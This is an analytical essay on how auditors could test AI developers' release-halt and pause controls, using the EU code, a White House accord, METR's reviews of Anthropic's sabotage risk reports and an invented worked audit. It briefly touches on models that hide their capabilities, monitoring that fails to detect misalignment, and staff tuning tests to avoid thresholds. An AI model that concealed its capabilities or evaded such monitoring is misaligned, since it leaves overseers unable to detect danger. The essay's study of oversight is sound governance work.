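The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets shorter reporting deadlines for some incidents than the American state laws do. A developer should send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

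These clocks start when the model's involvement becomes known, which can be well after the harm is known. If a hospital's systems fail on March 1 and investigators connect the failure to a model on March 20, the two-day clock starts on March 20. To test how quickly the developer's staff would make that connection, an auditor could give them an account of an outage with the model's role buried in the details and time them.

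The chapter's rule on halting is more useful to an auditor than most because it should leave a record at every release, even if the developer has never halted. The developer may go ahead with development, release or use only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the developer has to act before proceeding, which can mean holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A rule that only required developers to stop if a model is dangerous would leave no trace in a year without danger. Under this rule, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable several times a year, and an auditor can read each decision, see how close it was, and check whether the standard changed from one model to the next.

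Under the code, developers also assess their own frameworks, normally every 12 months, and this reliance on self-assessment is a weakness. They have to consider whether the framework is adequate and whether they followed it, including when and why they didn't. They also have to identify what they need to do to keep following it, which gives them a reason to check dormant controls. If a halt depends on someone who has left, the company would need to fix that to keep following its framework, even if nobody has broken a rule yet.

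Outside assessment under the EU code mainly covers models. Developers should have independent evaluators test a model's risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. These evaluators might find that a model can help someone build a weapon without learning whether the company could withdraw the model.

The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum first fine in Illinois. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

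### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

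The oversight structure has four layers. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and should make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that repairs happen.

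This is a sound structure for audits, and it goes further than the state laws, as their summaries describe them, by having auditors report to a board committee rather than to the managers whose launch a halt would stop. The emphasis on repairs is also welcome after the British exercises. But none of the four layers is a promise to halt, and the middle two test whether controls are working, which leaves the same gap as the Illinois audit. An internal team could truthfully tell the committee every quarter that all the controls it saw in operation were working, even if some controls had never been triggered.

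The agreement creates no regulatory requirement and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. Meanwhile, a board that wants more than a moral obligation could write the four layers into the committee's charter and the auditor's contract, with a list of dormant controls that somebody must test each year.

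### Between compliance and adequacy

In 2025, before any of these audit duties existed, Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed voluntary outside reviews of safety frameworks. They compared six kinds of reviewer and found that none has everything the work needs. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but know little about running compliance reviews. They therefore suggest combining the two for more ambitious reviews.

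The least thorough version of the proposed review would be nearly useless for a dormant control. The reviewer would look only at structural sources, such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company would only acknowledge that a review had happened. In the most thorough version, the reviewer would also examine internal procedures, staff interviews and technical systems, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

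Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy to a separate kind of review. That division makes sense for most rules, but not for the 48-hour rule for telling the board about a dangerous model. The company's ability to carry out that rule depends on its current people and machines. The compliance reviewer looks at past conduct, and the adequacy reviewer looks at whether the arrangements are good enough for the risk, so neither has any reason to test the rule by phoning nine directors on a Saturday and counting how many answer. An adequacy reviewer who took implementation seriously might make the calls, but could easily regard them as the compliance reviewer's job.

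To make frameworks easier to check, Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing vague, optional clauses with if-then commitments, such as naming the conditions under which a company must consult outside experts. This is good advice, because a reviewer can't check compliance with a clause that says a company "may consult" experts. But every new if-then commitment is a dormant control until its condition occurs, so a clearer framework could leave a reviewer with more rules that have never been used.

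The solution is to attach a standing duty to each conditional one. The rule would still require staff to tell the board within 48 hours, but would also require the company to keep two named deputies, reach five directors by phone once a quarter, and run one unannounced test a year. The company could breach these added duties even in a year without any danger, so an ordinary compliance review would catch a breach. Anthropic's old promise to rehearse a pause was a duty of this kind. Reviewers could also turn the framework into a set of processes and rate how mature each one is, which is another of the paper's options. They could then give a low rating to a halt procedure that exists only on paper, although maturity ratings depend heavily on who gives them.

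Homewood and colleagues also note that reviewers want to keep large clients and may be too lenient as a result. It is easy to be lenient about dormant controls, because a reviewer who approves one is unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

### What METR's reviews show about access

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with very different access.

| METR's review | What METR received |
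|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted and redacted drafts of the report, and other materials |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials |
| October 20, 2026 | The company's internal report only |
| November 5, 2026 | The private report and extensive other non-public data |

The first two rows refer to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR had less access for its October 2026 review than for the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the broader access it now gives.

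Even so, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have overestimated Anthropic's ability to detect danger, which every halt depends on. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a control that has never been triggered might also fail to trigger when it is needed.

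Because the reviewers had only a document, they couldn't search for incidents that Anthropic had not written down, time an escalation, or ask an engineer to show them how to stop a training run. The later review had far more material but still required judgment. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR handled the secrecy well by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An auditor of a halt could do the same to show readers which conclusions rest on records they can't read.

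Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether a trigger has occurred, but it matters much less for the steps that follow. An auditor doesn't need a theory of a model's goals to find out whether a cloud partner can switch off its copy of the model.

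To find that out, though, the auditor needs permission to run tests as well as read materials. According to DLA Piper, Illinois auditors will have access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules. But a developer might refuse to let the auditor plant a test result, call directors at night or switch off a route to a live model, arguing that the law doesn't mention such tests. The contract between developer and auditor could settle this before 2028 by allowing at least one unannounced test a year, on a date the auditor chooses, and by requiring the auditor to report publicly if the developer refuses.

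## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked audit of a release halt

An auditor with permission to run tests still has to choose ones that suit the control. The choice depends mainly on whether the trigger is a measurement or somebody's judgement, and on whether a machine or a person responds to it.

| Control | Trigger | Response | Cost of a false alarm | Who can change the threshold | Testing | What the first real demand revealed |
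|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | Measured | Automatic | 15 minutes without trading, or the rest of the day | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Artificial halt messages | In 1997, an outdated threshold; in 2020, delays in connected markets |
| Deepwater Horizon's deadman | Measured | Automatic once armed | Perhaps a cut pipe and a damaged ram | Engineers who reprogram it | A factory test; weekly tests of the ram only | Faults in both pods and a bent pipe |
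| Silicon Valley Bank's funding plan | Judged, partly from adjustable estimates | Discretionary | Borrowing costs and alarmed customers | Management | No test of Fed borrowing in 2022 | Collateral that arrived too late |
| UK pandemic plans | Judged | Discretionary | Disruption to ordinary life | Ministers | Cygnus and other exercises | Plans for the wrong disease, and unfinished repairs |
| minware's incident procedure | Judged | Discretionary | Some staff time | The company | A yearly tabletop exercise | No recorded demand |
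| Anthropic's pause commitment | Judged | Discretionary in practice | Weeks or months of delay | The board, on a proposal from managers | Promised exercises, no published results | No demand before the company dropped it |
| Anthropic's delays of November 2026 | No published standard | Discretionary | At least six weeks of delay | Managers | No published test | An ability to postpone a training run |
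| OpenAI's Critical rule | Judged | Discretionary in practice | Weeks of delay | OpenAI | No published test | A partial halt, and doubt about when the rule applied |
| Illinois incident reports | Judged | Required by law, but staff must file them | An unnecessary report | State lawmakers | None yet | In force from January 2027 |

Only the circuit breaker and the deadman act without a human decision. Simulation can test most of the circuit breaker, because an artificial message passes through the same computers as a real one and anyone can check the threshold against past prices. The Deepwater Horizon's crew didn't get the same benefit from automation, because their weekly tests bypassed the parts that the deadman relied on.

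Simulating a pause commitment doesn't test the two steps most likely to fail, which are judging an ambiguous result dangerous and giving up a launch because of it. Suppose that in a real case each of these steps has a 30% chance of failing, and each of the halt's other five steps has a 2% chance. The halt would fail about 56% of the time. If simulations led the company to fix every fault in the other five steps, the halt would still fail 51% of the time.

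The controls also differ in whether a halt puts a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. A market-wide halt stops every exchange at once, so none of them loses trades to another. An AI developer usually halts while its rivals continue, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise.

AI developers can also change their own triggers, while American exchanges need a regulator's approval to change theirs. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

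### One rule, seven steps

Outside audits of AI companies' controls may soon be common. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Suppose the AI company with the 48-hour biology rule hires such an auditor. The company has fixed the faults its tabletop exercise exposed. Under the current rule, it can't release a model until the board agrees if the model scores 60 or more on the biology tests, or if staff otherwise judge that it could substantially help a novice make a weapon. The company has released 14 models under the rule, and the highest score was 52.

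This is a fairly big job. In an illustrative audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days of work for auditing tests of dangerous capabilities and 80 for auditing incident response. A team of six could do these 180 days of work in about six weeks.

The auditor starts by checking the claim that no model has ever triggered the rule. Computing records show 16 models large enough to need the biology tests, two more than the company released. The company had given those two to a cloud partner as previews, which it didn't count as releases, and had never tested them. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's most visible system and misses a riskier one elsewhere.

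The auditor then tests each step of the halt.

| Step | Method | Evidence and result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Outside biologists repeat the tests on three models, and the auditor compares the tested files with the released ones | New scores are within four points of the old ones, and all 14 files match | Dangers that the tests don't measure, and models that hide what they can do |
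| Judge | Three outsiders decide the five highest-scoring past cases again, without seeing the company's conclusions, and staff judge an invented borderline case | The outsiders' written reasons support all five decisions; staff call the borderline case "inconclusive" | Judgement when a real launch depends on it |
| Notify | The auditor plants a score of 74 without warning | Message logs show that the board's secretary heard after 31 hours | The response to an unclear result |
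| Decide | The auditor phones directors at random hours, then runs a tabletop exercise | Five directors joined a call within nine hours, and the board voted to halt | A vote that would cost the company money |
| Carry out | Staff begin a practice launch of a harmless model, and the auditor has them stop it | Launch logs show that the company's own system stopped in 4 minutes and the partner's in 50 | A halt in the middle of a real launch |
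| Confirm | Testers send the practice model requests by all 11 known routes | Nothing answered after 50 minutes | Routes that nobody has listed |
| Resume | The auditor reads the rule and has an engineer try to restart the launch without the board's approval | The system refused, but the rule sets no limit on repeating a failed test | Weeks of pressure to restart |

Homewood and colleagues rate live tests of a company's systems, such as incident run-throughs, as highly confidential evidence. The company may therefore want the launch logs to stay on its premises, which is reasonable if next year's auditor can read them there.

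The rule doesn't limit repeated tests, which is a bigger fault than it looks. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time, five more runs give it a 67% chance of passing at least once. The rule should require staff to report every run and judge the model on all the results together.

### Joining the steps

So far the auditor has tested each step more or less on its own, and most steps worked. The last test runs the borderline case through the whole process, without warning, three days before a practice launch that staff believe is real.

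An evaluator marks the result "inconclusive". Since the tabletop exercise, the written rule has required staff to hold a launch while a result is in doubt, and she assumes her entry has held this one. But nobody updated the launch system, which holds a launch only when a result is marked "crossed". The countdown continues until the auditor ends the test.

The earlier tests missed this fault because the planted score of 74 was clearly over the threshold, and the practice launch stopped on a direct order. Brundage and colleagues describe the general problem as "safe components, unsafe assembly". An auditor should therefore run at least one end-to-end test and check most closely the points where one team or system passes work to another.

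Even without a fault like this, the first six steps must all work for the halt to take effect. If each works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all six work is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

Commercial pressure can make several steps fail together. If each step still works 95% of the time on average, shared failures raise the halt's chance of working above 74%, because the failures affect fewer occasions. In the extreme case, all six steps fail on the same 5% of occasions and the halt works 95% of the time.

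The danger is that failures are concentrated in the weeks when the company needs the halt. Suppose each step works 99% of the time in a quiet week and 80% of the time in a launch week, and 21% of weeks are launch weeks. Each step still averages 95%, and the halt would work in about 80% of all weeks, but it would work in 94% of quiet weeks and only 26% of launch weeks. An auditor who ran every drill in quiet weeks would see the 94% rate and be reassured.

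Launch weeks are also when a real trigger is most likely, because staff can't fully test a model until it is nearly finished. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people create biological weapons. The company was rushing to keep up with competitors at the time.

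Investors may add to the pressure. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, the largest offering on record. Its shares rose after it announced the November delays, so investors don't always punish a halt. But they might react differently if a test found the company's next product too dangerous to sell.

Gomez and colleagues warn that well-designed oversight may still fail under commercial pressure, and that auditors need evidence from the technical systems to back up what they learn about governance. The auditor should hold some of this company's surprise tests in launch weeks, even though managers will object, because staff will be busy and impatient, as they would be in a real case.

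### A graded opinion

Homewood and colleagues describe three scales for grading a company's commitments: pass or fail, degree of compliance, and the reviewer's confidence. A single pass-or-fail grade would leave out too much here, so the auditor answers four questions separately.

> The rule's design is inadequate until the company makes three repairs: it must treat previews for partners as releases, make the launch system hold any model with an inconclusive result, and stop staff from repeating a failed test until the model passes. The evidence supports the claim that the conditions for a halt never occurred among the 14 released models, whose highest score was 52. We cannot say the same of two previews, which the company never tested. The company showed that it is ready to act on a clear result. The board's secretary heard of a planted score after 31 hours, and in separate tests, five directors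 joined a call within nine hours and a practice launch stopped on all 11 known routes within 50 minutes. The company did not show that it is ready for an unclear result, which did not stop a practice launch. The rule is also untested under real pressure, because no released model has triggered it and none of our tests could have cost the company a launch. We therefore give no opinion on whether the board would hold back a model that it wanted to release.

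The auditor puts the untested part first because many people will read only the first lines. The auditor gives no overall grade, since three good grades could outweigh the one that matters most. The company can improve three of the four grades within a few months by making the repairs, testing the previews and repeating the exercise, but it can't improve the first without a real demand.

The parts of the opinion should also expire at different times. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They also cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three new models would come out between yearly audits, and the existing opinion would cover none of them. For this company, the finding on non-occurrence should lapse with the next model, and the finding on readiness should lapse when the launch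 system or a cloud partner changes. The finding on design could last a year if nobody edits the rule.

Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for an audit lasting several months, in which the auditors repeated the company's own tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". That conclusion is useful when a gate sometimes blocks a release, but at this company it would show only that the gate allowed the release of a model with a low score.

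### False comfort and silence

A critic could object that even this careful opinion will mislead people, because the company can put "readiness: shown" in a press release and leave out the rest. Customers will remember that an auditor came, and employees may worry less about the rule because somebody has checked it. Homewood and colleagues warn that wrongly finding a company compliant creates a false sense of security inside and outside the company.

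The companies' dealings with evaluators strengthen the objection. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are legitimate, but a company that can remove confidential details such as a launch date can probably also remove a statement that a control is untested.

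But issuing no audit opinion gives more false comfort, because people then have only the published rule, which reads as though it works. Many of Anthropic's critics had trusted its pause commitment on that basis. Few companies have promised anything that would correct this impression. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from the frameworks it scored. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. On external audit, the AI company G42 scored 90%, partly for promising a yearly check of compliance with its framework. OpenAI scored 50% because it promises outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

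A published opinion also lets people compare companies. Amodei argues that developers copy a responsible practice once job candidates start to cite it as their reason for joining a rival. Candidates could do this if both companies published opinions and one had shown readiness while the other had refused the tests, but not if neither company published anything.

The reply seems stronger, as long as readers notice what the auditor didn't test. The auditor could easily check this before publication by showing 200 people the rule alone and another 200 the rule with the opinion, and asking both groups how likely the company is to hold back a dangerous model. If the typical answer is 60% in the first group and 75% in the second, the opinion is making people more confident in a rule with a known fault and an untested decision, and the auditor should rewrite the opinion. The audit contract should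 also require the company to publish the full opinion if it mentions the audit at all, and let the auditor publicly correct a misleading summary.

### Making the rule easier to audit

Ten years of honest opinions that all begin with "untested" would still be unsatisfactory. The company could redesign the rule so that it produces more evidence.

One way to do this is to add lower thresholds that trigger often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Suppose five of the invented company's 14 models scored above 40. If passing 40 had required a two-day hold and a board decision, the board would have made five such decisions in three years, and the holds would have added ten days of delay in total.

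Those five holds would show whether the warnings arrive and the launch system responds to them. They would show little about whether the board would accept a long delay, so the company could set stricter holds for higher scores, for example two days at 40, two weeks at 50 and no release without the board's agreement at 60. Holding a popular model for two weeks would be better evidence of the board's willingness than a vote in an exercise. The auditor should also check for scores just below 40, because staff who want to avoid the holds may adjust the tests until models score 38 or 39. Six such scores among 20 models would need an explanation.

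A halt by default is probably the best of the redesigns. The launch system would keep every model locked until named people signed a release, so a lost message or an absent director would stop a launch instead of letting it through. Under the present rule, six steps must work to hold back a dangerous model. With a reliable lock on every route, only detection, judgement and the decision would have to work. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance of holding the model back rises from 74% to 86%. In the launch week described above, it rises from 26% to 51%.

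A default halt also produces evidence at every launch, much as the EU code's rule on acceptable risk should. The auditor can read each signed release, ask the signers what evidence they looked at, and count how often anyone refused. After a dozen harmless models, people may sign without reading. To check for this, the auditor could occasionally remove the biology results from a file and see whether anybody notices before signing. A default halt will delay some harmless launches because a signer is ill or unreachable, so the company needs deputies who can sign. If it handles delays by giving more people an emergency override, the halt will offer little protection.

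Advance notice of any change to a trigger would protect the other two redesigns. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Every developer with a voluntary framework can do the same. Notice wouldn't prevent revisions, but it would make it harder to revise a policy for a particular model about to fail. The company could publish each proposed change 60 days ahead, with its reasons, and judge any model already in training by the old threshold. Stricter thresholds could apply at once.

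The auditor could then compare the dated proposal with the test results that managers had seen by that day. Anthropic already promises to try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap simply because it can't meet them. An auditor could check a similar promise about triggers by finding out whether the next model was expected to cross the old threshold when somebody proposed the new one.

A notice period causes needless delay when the old threshold is plainly wrong. If a faulty test gave harmless models scores of 70, the company would have to hold them for two months before it could correct the rule. It could allow faster corrections if an outside expert confirmed the fault and the board published the decision the same day. The auditor should then examine every fast correction, because a company that wanted to release a model that had failed a sound test would probably try this exception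 first.
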